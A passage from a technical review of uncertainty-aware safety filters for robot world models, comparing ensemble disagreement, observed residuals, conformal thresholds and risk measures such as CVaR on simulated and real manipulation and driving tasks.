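If a new trajectory comes from the same source as the calibration data, then with probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, at most a fraction $\alpha_{\text{trans}}$ of its steps will score above $\epsilon$. Using each trajectory's highest score instead would extend the guarantee to every step, but Seo and colleagues found that this set thresholds too high to catch many unfamiliar transitions.

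The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data. It sets no minimum on how many unfamiliar transitions the filter will catch, because the calibration set contains none. At the 5% settings, it still allows five false alarms in a familiar run of 100 steps, and more than five in one familiar run in twenty. It also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so the coverage of a particular threshold can vary. With only 30 trajectories, as in the Jenga test, the share of familiar runs that a threshold covers has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points around 90%.

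The filter itself can break the assumption that new trajectories resemble the old ones. Cao and Bansal note that the calibration data for a similar guarantee in their own method may contain no recovery actions. A fallback controller that pulls an arm back in an unusual way can produce high scores in a situation that was familiar a second earlier.

### The simulated car

In the car experiments, a numerical solver can compute the true safety value, so the correct answer is known. The car obeys every command exactly, like car B. In one experiment, it fails if it goes more than 0.6 metres above or below the centre line. The 1,000 training trajectories never enter this region, so the filter can learn about it only through the uncertainty signal. Seo and colleagues trained a filter with each of six signals and calibrated every threshold on the same held-out data. Balanced accuracy is the average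 of the first two columns.

| Signal | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states refused | Balanced accuracy | Runs without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JRD | 93% | 95% | 0.94 | 97% |
| Variance of the means | 89% | 97% | 0.93 | 94% |
| Ensemble inside the RSSM | 85% | 98% | 0.91 | 93% |
| Density of latent and action | 98% | 88% | 0.93 | 77% |
| Maximum predicted variance | 79% | 88% | 0.83 | 79% |
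| Density of latent alone | 99% | 56% | 0.78 | 64% |

The maximum predicted variance measures noise and does clearly worse than either measure of disagreement. The density methods estimate how common an input was in the training data. The version that uses only the latent accepts 44% of the unsafe states, which supports the decision to score transitions instead of predicted states.

JRD and the variance of the means are much closer in performance. JRD accepts more of the safe states but refuses slightly fewer of the unsafe ones. Its runs were safer, perhaps because training on a more accurate safety value produces a better fallback controller.

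The threshold matters more than the choice between these two signals. Raising the JRD threshold by 0.3, about an eighth of the maximum possible score for ten networks, increased the share of unsafe states accepted from 5% to 56%. Lowering it by the same amount reduced the share of safe states accepted from 93% to 85%.

In another experiment, the car had to avoid a circular obstacle. The training data were 1,000 expert trajectories that stayed well clear of it and 50 random ones, some of which hit it. A filter that used only the labelled failures accepted 30% of the unsafe states, while UNISafe accepted 5%. UNISafe's advantage depends on gaps in the data. With no random trajectories, the balanced accuracy was 0.50 for the simpler filter and 0.84 for UNISafe, but with 500 it was 0.97 for both.

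The car could also avoid the obstacle by driving out of the image, into an area that was safe but unfamiliar to the model. Seo and colleagues therefore switched off the uncertainty penalty there, using the car's true position from the simulator. So a model's ignorance alone can make a filter too cautious, even in a world without noise. A real robot would need another way to know that an unfamiliar place is harmless.

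### Block plucking

In a simulated manipulation task, a robot arm has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block lands on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions, with the same controller proposing the actions. A run counts as incomplete if time runs out before the robot succeeds or fails.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Incomplete | Steps overridden |
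|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Labelled failures only | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7% |
| With density estimate | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 28% |
| With maximum predicted variance | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 39% |
| With variance of the means | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 51% |
| With JRD | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 38% |

Switching from the variance of the means to JRD reduced needless intervention but did not prevent more failures. Incomplete runs fell from 0.28 to 0.08, and safe successes rose from 0.54 to 0.72. The failure rate was 0.18 with the variance of the means and 0.20 with JRD, a difference about as large as the sampling error for 1,000 starts. The filter using the variance of the means kept the robot from finishing so often that the robot succeeded less often with it than with no filter.

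JRD still overrode more than a third of all steps, and how much this interferes with the task depends on the controller. With a controller trained by imitation, UNISafe reduced the failure rate from 0.44 to 0.15 but raised the rate of incomplete runs from 0.04 to 0.28. Seo and colleagues do not report how the variance of the means performed with this controller, so it is unclear whether JRD would have kept its advantage.

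They also tested whether a penalty could replace the filter, by training a controller whose reward fell in proportion to the JRD. It failed in 63% of runs. Adding UNISafe to the same controller cut failures to 26%, though 33% of runs were then incomplete. A penalized controller can still accept uncertainty if the reward is high enough, whereas with the filter no reward can offset a low safety value.

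### Jenga and an outside test

In the hardware test, a robot arm had to remove a block from a Jenga tower without collapsing it. The training data contained 480 successful trajectories, 90 failures and 150 random trajectories without contact. Seo and colleagues then replayed the actions from 50 runs that had ended in a collapse. The tower fell in 82% of replays with a filter that accounted only for labelled failures, and in 8% with UNISafe, which overrode 19% of the steps.

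This large effect on a real robot shows that treating unfamiliar transitions as hazards can prevent failures. The hardware tests did not include an unseparated signal, so they are not evidence for separating noise from ignorance. They also replayed only failed runs, so they don't measure how often UNISafe would have interrupted a good one. In a separate demonstration, a person steering the arm could tilt and move blocks carefully without the filter interfering.

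Cao and Bansal saw much more interference in another simulated task, where an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They changed the time step or delayed the camera images, so that the world model no longer matched the robot. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of all the filters they compared, but its JRD repeatedly crossed the threshold and the robot often stalled. Cao and Bansal suggest that disagreement is more common in complicated manipulation tasks. The fallback controller also tended to move the arm into unfamiliar states from which it could not recover. The changes did make the model unreliable, so some of these alarms may have been correct, and the result doesn't show that familiar noise caused the stalling.

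### What the comparison leaves open

Seo and colleagues call their main baseline "TotalUncertainty" and describe it as a signal that does not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Each network in its ensemble predicts only a mean, with the variance fixed at one, and the signal is the variance of those means. In the standard variance decomposition, this is the epistemic part. The total would also include the average of the networks' predicted variances, and none of the filters used that sum.

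The block-plucking experiment therefore compares two measures of disagreement, and only JRD divides the disagreement by the predicted noise. Networks take longer to agree on the average of a noisy target, which could well explain why the baseline intervened so often. But some of the noise may have come from the RSSM rather than the environment, because the networks learn to predict sampled latents. The networks also differ in their training, since only those used for JRD learn a variance. The experiment supports correcting disagreement for noise, but it doesn't show how a filter based on actual total uncertainty would have performed.

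A test of the separation would also need noise of a known size, and none of the tasks had it. The car had deterministic dynamics, and Seo and colleagues describe its aleatoric uncertainty as limited. In the block simulator, they randomized the starting positions but added no random disturbances to the blocks' motion during a run. A harder version varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. Weight and friction are hidden from the camera, so this version could have been informative, but they did not compare JRD with the other uncertainty signals there. The Jenga tower behaved unpredictably, but nobody measured how much of this was noise.

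Car A, from later work by Seo and Bajcsy, would suit a test of false alarms. A researcher could train one filter with the flips and one without, using the same coverage of the arena, and compare the share of familiar open ground that each rejects. If the method separates randomness from model ignorance, the two shares should be about equal.

In the arm experiments, the ensemble models each number in the RSSM's categorical latent as an independent Gaussian, which can inflate the JRD. Suppose one network gives two categories probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 10% and 90%. The JRD is 0.49 when the outcomes are treated as categories but 0.67 in the Gaussian version, partly because the Gaussian version counts the two categories as separate evidence when one determines the other. If the probabilities are instead 60% and 40% against 40% and 60%, both versions give about 0.04.

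This mismatch does limited damage, because networks that agree still get a score of zero, and calibration corrects for any distortion that affects all transitions equally. The deterministic memory may be a bigger problem. It makes up 512 of the 1,536 numbers in the latent, and the current latent and action determine its next value exactly. The best predicted variance for those numbers is therefore close to zero. JRD divides by this variance, so tiny differences between the networks can produce a high score even for a familiar transition.

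### How noise returns through a single threshold

Even with a good measure of disagreement, noise can still affect the filter if it compares every score with the same threshold. JRD only partly corrects for noise, and familiar but random situations also produce new combinations of objects, about which the networks may disagree. Suppose a designer calibrates on 100 trajectories. In 20 of them the robot drives over noisy ground, and the leftover disagreement gives each a score of 0.04. The other 80 each score 0.001. A threshold meant to cover 90% of familiar trajectories is the 91st smallest score, which is 0.04.

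The robot then reaches an unfamiliar place with little noise, where the JRD is 0.02. This is 20 times the normal score for quiet ground but only half the threshold, so the filter accepts the transition.

| Situation | Score | One threshold of 0.04 | Threshold of 0.001 for quiet ground and 0.04 for noisy ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and quiet | 0.001 | accepts | accepts |
| Familiar and noisy | 0.04 | accepts | accepts |
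| Unfamiliar and quiet | 0.02 | accepts | refuses |

If noisy trajectories are rare, the filter makes the opposite error. With the settings for block plucking, the threshold is the 96th smallest of 100 scores. If five trajectories are noisy, the threshold is 0.04. If only four are, it drops by a factor of 40 to 0.001, and the filter raises an alarm on all noisy ground. The conformal guarantee holds in both cases because it covers familiar trajectories as a whole, not each kind of ground separately.

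Mootz and colleagues measured a similar effect in a filter with a different kind of calibration. In their simulation, a planner pushes a ball through a maze in which one block changes position between runs. They set the threshold so that the filter should accept at most 2% of hazardous actions. A filter using the planner's own latent met this target overall, accepting 1.8%, but it accepted 15% of the actions that were hazardous because of the block. The latent had not kept the block's position, although the block was visible in the images.

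The same filter refused 30% of the safe actions, and the planner reached its goal in 39% of runs. A filter with a separate encoder, trained only to predict safety, refused 16% of the safe actions, and the planner reached its goal in 72% of runs. The maze has deterministic dynamics, so noise did not cause the extra refusals. If a latent merges a safe situation with a dangerous one, a cautious filter has to treat both as dangerous, and separating the two kinds of uncertainty will not help.

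### Local thresholds

One remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of situation. A trajectory may include both quiet and noisy situations, so the designer would give it a score for each and calibrate the two sets of scores separately. Each group then gets its own limit on false alarms, provided it has enough data. Conformal calibration needs at least 9 trajectories per group for a 10% limit and 19 for a 5% limit. The 30 calibration trajectories from the Jenga test could support three groups at most, and each threshold would be its group's highest score, so a single unusual recording could determine it.

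Deciding which group a new situation belongs to is harder. The designer could sort transitions by the ensemble's predicted noise, but in an unfamiliar place that prediction is an extrapolation and may be too high, as in the tests by Wimmer and colleagues. In the example, a wrong prediction of noise would put the unfamiliar place in the noisy group, whose threshold of 0.04 would let it through.

It is safer to form the groups from something the robot knows independently of the model, such as its position on a map or the stage of the task. A place that fits no group can get the strictest threshold, which reduces the risk of missing an unfamiliar hazard but will cause false alarms in new places that are merely noisy.

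### A relative threshold for measured states

A filter can also adjust its tolerance to the noise automatically. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a filter, called UPSi, for robots whose state consists of measured quantities such as positions and angles. UPSi reuses Infoprop's ratio $G$, the noise variance divided by the sum of the noise and disagreement variances.

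UPSi treats a prediction as reliable if the average of $G$ over all coordinates is at least $\xi$. This threshold was 0.9 in two of the three test environments and 0.7 in the third. For a single coordinate, $\xi = 0.9$ allows the disagreement variance to be up to a ninth of the noise variance, so the filter tolerates more disagreement where there is more noise.

This fixes the problem with Infoprop's single-step limit. In the earlier example, UPSi would reject the unfamiliar state, where $G$ is 0.02, and accept the familiar, noisy one, where $G$ is 0.98.

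A relative limit can also misjudge predictions. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 millimetre and the networks' means vary by half a millimetre, $G$ is 0.8 and the prediction fails, although such a small disagreement would rarely matter. If the networks wrongly predict noise with a standard deviation of a metre in an unfamiliar place, their means can vary by 30 centimetres and the prediction still passes. Averaging over coordinates can also hide a complete lack of knowledge about one of them. The simulated drone has 12 coordinates, so if $G$ is 0 for one and 1 for the rest, the average is 0.92, which is above the limit of 0.9. In the cart-pole task, which has four coordinates and a limit of 0.7, the average would be 0.75 and the prediction would also pass.

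UPSi plans several steps ahead and searches for the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies its constraints. For each step, it predicts a region that should contain every state the noise could produce. That region must stay clear of failures, the predictions must be reliable, and the plan must end where the robot can remain safe. An action is therefore blocked outright if the model is too ignorant to predict its results reliably, while noise blocks it only if the region touches a failure. For example, a car with random steering could drive freely in open space but not right beside a wall. UNISafe averages over the random outcomes instead of checking the whole region.

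Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the predicted regions contain all possible states if, among other conditions, the networks do not underestimate the noise and have negligible bias wherever $G$ is high enough. They checked this on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with added noise of a known size, and all 100,000 simulated trajectories stayed inside the regions. They assumed that the model was already in familiar states, so the check did not test whether $G$ can distinguish noise from ignorance.

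They then used a simplified version of UPSi, without the formal guarantee, while controllers learned to move a pendulum, a cart-pole and a drone. It substantially reduced safety violations compared with an earlier filter that used an ensemble but did not limit disagreement, and the controllers performed about as well as without a filter. UPSi intervened often, changing 46% to 96% of actions for the cart-pole and 81% to 100% for the drone across the eight training runs, although each change may have been very small.

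| | UNISafe | UPSi |
|---|---|---|
| State | learned from images | measured quantities |
| Unreliable if | JRD exceeds one calibrated threshold | noise makes up too small a share of the variance |
| Response | switches to a fallback controller | makes the smallest acceptable change |
| Time per decision | under 0.1 seconds | 0.04 to 0.1 seconds for the pendulum, 10 to 26 for the drone |

Dyna-SAuR, introduced in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is closer to UNISafe in design. It also works with measured states, but it learns its filter from rollouts and counts leaving the reliable region as a failure. It judges reliability by applying a fixed limit to Infoprop's entropy, so it has the same weakness in noisy places.

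A designer could apply UPSi's ratio to the latent ensemble in UNISafe, but the ratio would mean something different there. Randomness from sampling the latent would count as noise and make the predictions look more reliable. The memory coordinates have almost no noise, so even slight disagreement about them would make the predictions look less reliable. A latent filter that limits this ratio would therefore probably have to leave out the memory coordinates and use targets without sampling noise.

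## When the model is wrong and the ensemble agrees

A safety filter that uses ensemble disagreement blocks an action if the networks disagree about its outcome. If they agree, the filter allows the action, on the assumption that the model is accurate there and any remaining spread in the prediction comes from the environment's randomness. That assumption fails if all the networks make the same mistake.

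The effect of a shared mistake depends on when it arose. If the networks made it during training, the learned variance includes it, as Jiménez and colleagues showed with an ensemble that smoothed over a rapidly oscillating curve. If the world changed after training, the networks never saw the error, so their predictions can be narrow as well as wrong. The table compares both cases with genuine noise, and the mean squared prediction error is 0.5 in every row.

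| Situation | True noise | Squared shared error | Predicted variance | Variance of the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar noise | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mistake already made in training | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0 |
| World changed after training | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 |

Noise that the model saw in training and an error it learned there produce the same estimates of randomness and ignorance. After the world changes, both estimates are low, so even a filter that used total uncertainty would not flag the change.

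Jiménez and colleagues point out that limited data and regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting every fluctuation, bias even networks that could represent the true rule. *JUCAL* argues that ensembles stop counting model error as noise once the models are expressive enough, but this is true only of error that comes from too simple a class of models. In Jiménez and colleagues' synthetic test, an ensemble trained on 500 points still had an average bias of 0.100, while its members' means typically varied by only about 0.06. They recommend treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the reducible uncertainty.

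### Rollouts that drift to familiar states

Ensemble agreement can also mislead in latent rollouts, because every step after the first starts from an imagined state. Disagreement at step 20 indicates how well the data support the transition out of that state, but not whether the real robot would be in it.

Berger and colleagues tested whether disagreement tracks the error that builds up over a rollout. They trained RSSMs with Gaussian and with categorical latents on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and moving a cheetah, a hopper and a two-legged walker. They used five random seeds for each combination and five additional networks per model to measure disagreement. For each seed and task, they chose the ten states with the lowest disagreement as familiar starting points and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones, and generated ten 50-step rollouts from each.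 They used an extra decoder to convert the imagined states into body positions and compared these with the positions the simulator produced under the same actions.

In imagined rollouts from familiar starts, disagreement stayed low while the physical error grew. From unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high but soon fell to the familiar level, even though the physical error grew. When the model instead received a real observation at every step, its error after an unfamiliar start shrank because the observations corrected its state. A fall in disagreement would have reflected a real improvement in that case, but it did not in the imagined rollouts.

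Berger and colleagues attribute the fall in disagreement to an attractor: the RSSM's transitions pull a rollout towards latent states that are common in the training data, whether or not the real system would go there. Their plots show rollouts from unfamiliar starts joining the most common paths through the latent space, though they describe this evidence as observations rather than definitive findings. When an ensemble predicted measured states instead, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement stayed high. Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar starts because disagreement there was extreme, so some decline was likely even without an attractor. However, that selection doesn't explain why disagreement stayed low as the physical error grew.

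A late step in a rollout can therefore yield a correct split between the two kinds of uncertainty, but for the wrong state. Suppose car B enters its unrecorded strip, and the ensemble's JRD is 0.9 for three steps. The rollout then jumps to a well-recorded patch of noisy ground, where the networks agree on a wide prediction. The outcome looks random but well understood if we judge it by the final step alone. Averaging over 50 steps hardly helps, since three scores of 0.9 and 47 of zero average 0.054. UNISafe avoids this problem because its safety value keeps the worst moment of the rollout, so high disagreement early on still counts. This doesn't help with rollouts like those from familiar starts, where disagreement was low throughout.

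Kwon and colleagues found a similar problem in their driving model, whose imagined states gradually lost information about obstacles. They used disagreement among five prediction networks to classify whether rollouts had an obstacle ahead. The AUC was 0.52 after one imagined step and 0.51 after fifteen, about the same as guessing. An obstacle is not necessarily unfamiliar, so even a good measure of ignorance could score low on this test. Still, the disagreement gave the planner no warning that its predictions were losing information about the obstacle.

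Agreement carries some information. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, measured the rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error in several models of a simulated cheetah. For five predictors that shared a frozen image encoder, it was 0.68 when the actions were typical of the task and 0.03 when they were random. For two other types of model, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, it was 0.78 and 0.42. Adding a measure of distance from the training data slightly improved the ranking for the predictors with the frozen encoder, but the same formula lowered the correlations for the other two to 0.76 and 0.39. Disagreement can therefore rank predictions usefully near the training data, but how far beyond that it remains useful has to be checked for each model.

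### Changes that none of the networks read

Khan and Šiljak changed the physics of a simulated world after training. Their block-pushing model receives three camera frames, encoded by a frozen network, along with the pusher's position and velocity. It can learn about the block only from the images. They trained three predictors on random resamples of the data and compared 200 simulated runs with and without each change. A small additional network converted the predictions into block positions, so they could measure physical error in pixels. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its value in the unchanged runs.

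| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, so the block keeps sliding | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Unexpected shove of 80 pixels | 11.2 | 1.00 |
| Different lighting, same physics | unaffected | 1.13 |

Ensemble disagreement rose most for the harmless change and fell on the slippery floor. With the alarm threshold set to give false alarms in 5% of unchanged runs, only 2% of slippery-floor runs triggered an alarm.

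Their explanation is that the networks cannot disagree about a part of the input that none of them uses. Suppose each network $k$ uses its input $x$ only through the same summary $g(x)$, so that its prediction for action $a$ is $r_k(g(x), a)$. If a change in the floor does not change $g(x)$, each network's prediction stays the same, and so does their disagreement. Training more networks from different starting weights would add more versions of $r_k$, but would not help if they all ignored the same part of the input.

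To test what information the networks use, Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of the block's motion. On the slippery floor, this changed the prediction error by less than 3%. Replacing the earlier frames with frames from a different run raised the error by between 6% and 65% across floors and models. The networks therefore use what the earlier frames show but make little use of how the block moved between them. A separate classifier could distinguish slippery runs from normal ones using the same encoded frames, with an AUC of 0.77, so the information was available.

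On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current frame and the action almost determine the next frame. Training on this data therefore did little to make the networks learn about motion. Khan and Šiljak expect that training on varied floors would fix this problem, but a model could still fail to learn about any other property that never varied in its data.

This account explains why disagreement didn't rise on the slippery floor, but not why it fell. Disagreement was normally higher when the block moved more, and on the slippery floor the block moved almost twice as far as usual.

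The ensemble also had only three members, each trained for about 5% as many steps as the published model, and their errors were more than twice as large. Comparing each changed run with its unchanged twin cancels any uniform effect on disagreement, but better training could change the alarm rates. The published model also ignored the block's motion, so undertraining probably did not cause that result. The drift towards familiar states did not recur in this model, whose disagreement kept rising over 50 imagined steps. But disagreement became less informative, as its rank correlation with physical error fell from 0.56 after one step to 0.22 after fifteen.

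Cao and Bansal saw the same failure in UNISafe, whose world model has recurrent memory. They trained a DreamerV3 model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car travelled 1.5 times as fast. The JRD was about the same inside and outside the zone, and in their example it stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

Neither Berger and colleagues nor Khan and Šiljak varied the transition noise. The control tasks in Berger and colleagues' RSSM study are almost deterministic. According to the appendix, their ensemble predicted the RSSM's next deterministic memory, which the current latent state and action determine, so its targets would have contained little noise even if the tasks had been noisier. Khan and Šiljak used a deterministic simulator and say that their results don't cover random processes. Both studies show that networks can agree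 while the model is wrong, but not how often a wide prediction on which the networks agree reflects randomness.

In a random world, even a perfect model's rollout will differ from the real run, so a difference between the two doesn't by itself show that the model is wrong. If a position drifts at random with variance $\sigma^2$ per step, the mean squared difference between two independent runs from the same starting point is $2k\sigma^2$ after $k$ steps. To test the model, a researcher would have to repeat the real run many times and compare the spread of outcomes with the spread of the rollouts.

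### What the observed residual measures

The observed residual is the gap between a prediction and the observation that follows. Because it uses the real outcome, it can reveal a mistake that all the networks share. On the slippery floor, Khan and Šiljak's one-step residual rose to 2.08 times its normal value. At the step of the 80-pixel shove to the block, it rose to 5.08 times normal and raised an alarm in 85% of runs, compared with 6% for disagreement.

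But noise also increases the residual. The average squared residual includes both the noise variance and the squared error of the predicted mean, and only the squared error reflects the model's ignorance. A large residual can therefore come from a coin toss whose odds the model has learned or from a rule it has learned incorrectly. Prediction errors draw curious agents to a noisy television for the same reason.

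Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, observed this sensitivity in DreamerV3, where the KL divergence from posterior to prior increased as they injected stronger noise into a simulated vehicle's sensors. Their system ignores the sensors that cause the most surprise. Cao and Bansal instead trust the world model less when the residual is large. Each response is right for some causes of a large residual, but the residual's size alone doesn't identify the cause.

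The choice of residual matters too. *Reading the Room* (2026) reports two groups of states in a small DreamerV3 model that had the same KL surprise, about 24 nats, but a ninefold difference in image reconstruction error. The paper also tested an ensemble, which became very good at detecting noisy images as it grew, with an AUC of up to 0.97, but could barely separate these two groups.

The classical way to handle noise is to divide the squared residual by the variance the model expects. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this for the Kalman filter. With residual vector $r$ and predicted covariance $S$, the normalised score is $r^\top S^{-1} r$, which follows a chi-squared distribution if the model is correct. For one coordinate, the score should then average 1. An unusually large score indicates a fault.

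Applied to the situations in the opening table, the normalised score gives these results.

| Situation | Average squared residual | Predicted variance | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar noise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mistake already made in training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| World changed after training | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 |

Normalising makes a change in the world stand out from familiar noise, but it cannot reveal a mistake that the model has already learned to treat as noise.

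The direction of the residual offers further evidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (*How Uncertain Is My Action?*, 2026) study robots whose motors distort commands, for example by rotating every movement by the same angle. They prove that the overall size of the residual, even after normalising, mixes the effect of such a fault with the model's own error. The size can even fall if the fault cancels a bias or makes the robot move less, which makes it easier to predict.

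The ACTUS method uses the world model to calculate how each suspected fault would shift the next latent. It measures only the part of the residual that lies in those directions and adds up the evidence over many steps. Random errors tend to cancel in this sum, while evidence of a constant fault accumulates. For the weakest faults, the size of the residual had an AUC between 0.44 and 0.60. Across all faults, the directional score's AUC was up to 0.38 higher. In a simulated pushing task, faults reduced the success rate from 87% to 65%, and ACTUS restored it to 86% by estimating the fault and adjusting the commands.

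ACTUS works because the designer has listed the possible faults in advance. A slippery floor changes how an object responds, and a transformation of the robot's commands may not be able to reproduce that change. Li and colleagues flag unlisted faults by the part of the residual that the listed faults don't explain, but that part again includes ordinary model error.

All of these tests require an observation, so Wen and colleagues left reconstruction error and one-step error out of their test on imagined states. A robot can learn from a residual that the floor is slippery and slow down before the next turn, but it cannot compute that residual until after the step that reveals the slipperiness.

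### Adaptive sets built from the residual

Cao and Bansal use past residuals to decide how cautiously to judge the next action. Their filter repeats the following steps.

1. It measures the distance $e_t$ between the latent state that the world model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the new observation.
2. It sets a radius $q_{t+1}$ large enough to cover a chosen share of the errors so far. If recent errors have exceeded the radius too often, it increases that share.
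3. It draws a ball of this radius around the predicted next latent state. A cap, $q_{\max}$, calibrated on recorded trajectories, limits the radius.
4. It searches the ball for the state with the lowest safety value, and switches to the fallback controller if that value is too low.

The second step uses adaptive conformal inference, which changes its target as data arrive. With $\alpha$ for the share of errors that may exceed the radius, and $\lambda$ for the speed of adaptation, the update is

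$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,\big(\alpha - \mathbf{1}[e_t > q_t]\big).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[e_t > q_t]$ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal use $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, so each error outside the radius lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and each error inside raises it by 0.01. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.2, five errors in a row outside the radius lower it to zero, and the radius then goes to its cap.

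Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the error can exceed the capped radius. With their simulation settings and a run of 100 steps, there is at least a 95% probability that it does so in no more than 47% of steps. The 47% is the sum of the 20% target, the 10% allowance in the calibration and a 17% term that shrinks as the run gets longer. The guarantee assumes that new trajectories resemble the calibration data, and it covers only prediction errors. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

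In the test with the slippery zone, the residual rose sharply as soon as the car entered. The ball grew, its worst state had a low safety value, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle. The car entered the zone several steps before it would have reached the obstacle. If the obstacle had been right at the edge of the zone, the residual might not have risen until the car hit it.

In the simulated task of placing a globe on a shelf, their filter had the fewest failures under normal conditions and a success rate similar to the other methods'. Changed time steps and delayed images often stalled UNISafe. Under those conditions, their filter had more failures than UNISafe but the highest success rate. It also left more runs incomplete than under normal conditions, partly because the robot's main controller had never learned to resume a task after an interruption.

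Cao and Bansal replayed successful and failed throws in 480 runs on a real robot arm, which had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Under normal conditions, every filter rescued many of the failed throws. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out, UNISafe and the residual-based filter still rescued many throws, while the other two filters prevented few failures. When images were delayed by ten steps, about two thirds of a second, the residual-based filter rescued twice as many throws as the best competing filter. In the delayed run they show, UNISafe's ensemble disagreement stayed below its threshold even though the predictions were wrong. This is good evidence that residuals can expose errors that an ensemble misses. However, the replays followed fixed actions until a filter intervened, so they don't show how the robot would have continued its task afterwards.

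The delayed run also shows that the method is sensitive to noise. The residual spiked partway through, when the arm grasped the dustpan and the tomato bounced chaotically. None of the experiments varied such randomness separately from model error, so they don't show how much harm these false signals do.

The ball also has the same radius in every latent direction, even if noise affects only a few of them. Cao and Bansal note that the ball may contain physically impossible states. Because the radius comes from all the errors so far, noise in one place can affect how the filter acts in another. Suppose half of a robot's recorded errors are 1.0, from a noisy floor, and half are 0.1, from a quiet one. The radius that covers 80% of them is 1.0, so the filter applies the noisy floor's margin when the robot returns to the quiet floor. If no state within that distance has a low safety value, the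 robot drives on as before. Near an obstacle, the fallback controller may take over even though the model predicts the quiet floor accurately.

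## Randomness that remains dangerous after separation

Car A can crash even when every network predicts the correct odds for its turns. Suppose it is passing an obstacle on its left, on ground that the recordings cover well, and the controller commands a right turn. Every network predicts a 50% chance that the car turns left instead. Because the networks agree, UNISafe's disagreement score stays near zero and doesn't lead the filter to block the turn. The decision then depends on UNISafe's safety value, which averages the two outcomes. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their safety equation doesn't account for aleatoric uncertainty and so optimises for the expected safety violation.

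Random outcomes therefore need separate treatment. *Robust Visuomotor Policy Learning in Uncertain World Models* (Seo, 2026) pairs UNISafe with a second method, StressDream, which steers a video world model towards plausible but harmful outcomes that ordinary sampling might miss.

### Three ways to value a random outcome

An action could have a 0.9 probability of leading to a safe state with value +1 and a 0.1 probability of leading to a failure with value −1.

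Its expected value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A filter with a threshold of zero accepts the action, as it would any such gamble with a failure probability below 50%. The safety value also assumes that the robot will take the safest available actions afterwards. If the task controller instead proposes the same gamble twenty times, the filter can approve it each time, giving the robot an 88% chance of failing at least once.

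Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages only the worst outcomes. At level $\beta$, it is the mean of the worst share $\beta$ of the distribution. For this action and any $\beta$ of at least 0.1, that is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta = \frac{0.1\times(-1) + (\beta-0.1)\times 1}{\beta} = 1 - \frac{0.2}{\beta}.$$

CVaR is 0.6 at level 0.5, zero at 0.2 and −1 at 0.1. Chow, Tamar and colleagues note in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) that CVaR equals the expected value at level 1 and approaches the worst case as the level goes to zero. At level $\beta$, it also equals the lowest expected value an adversary can produce by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to $1/\beta$. At level 0.2, the adversary can raise the chance of failure from 0.1 to 0.5, which again gives an expected value of zero. *A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic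 Systems* (2019) uses CVaR in safety analysis because the designer can adjust how cautious the measure is.

The worst case over all possible outcomes is −1. It would still be −1 if the chance of failure were one in a billion, so a filter that uses it may refuse almost everything. Such a filter also cannot rank a 10% risk of failure above a 90% risk when the robot has no safe option left. Robust methods therefore limit the adversary to a set of plausible distributions. One such set, a KL ball, contains every distribution whose KL divergence from the model's prediction is at most a chosen radius.

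| Treatment | Value of the action | Decision at a threshold of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.8 | accept |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 0.6 | accept |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 0 | borderline |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −1 | refuse |
| Worst case in a KL ball of 0.1 nats | 0.49 | accept |
| Worst case in a KL ball of 1 nat | −0.38 | refuse |
| Worst case in a KL ball of 2.3 nats or more | −1 | refuse |

Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, explain that the worst case in a KL ball is a known risk measure, the entropic value at risk. A level of $\alpha$ corresponds to a radius of $-\ln\alpha$, so a level of 0.1 gives a radius of 2.3 nats. At the same level, this measure is always at least as cautious as CVaR.

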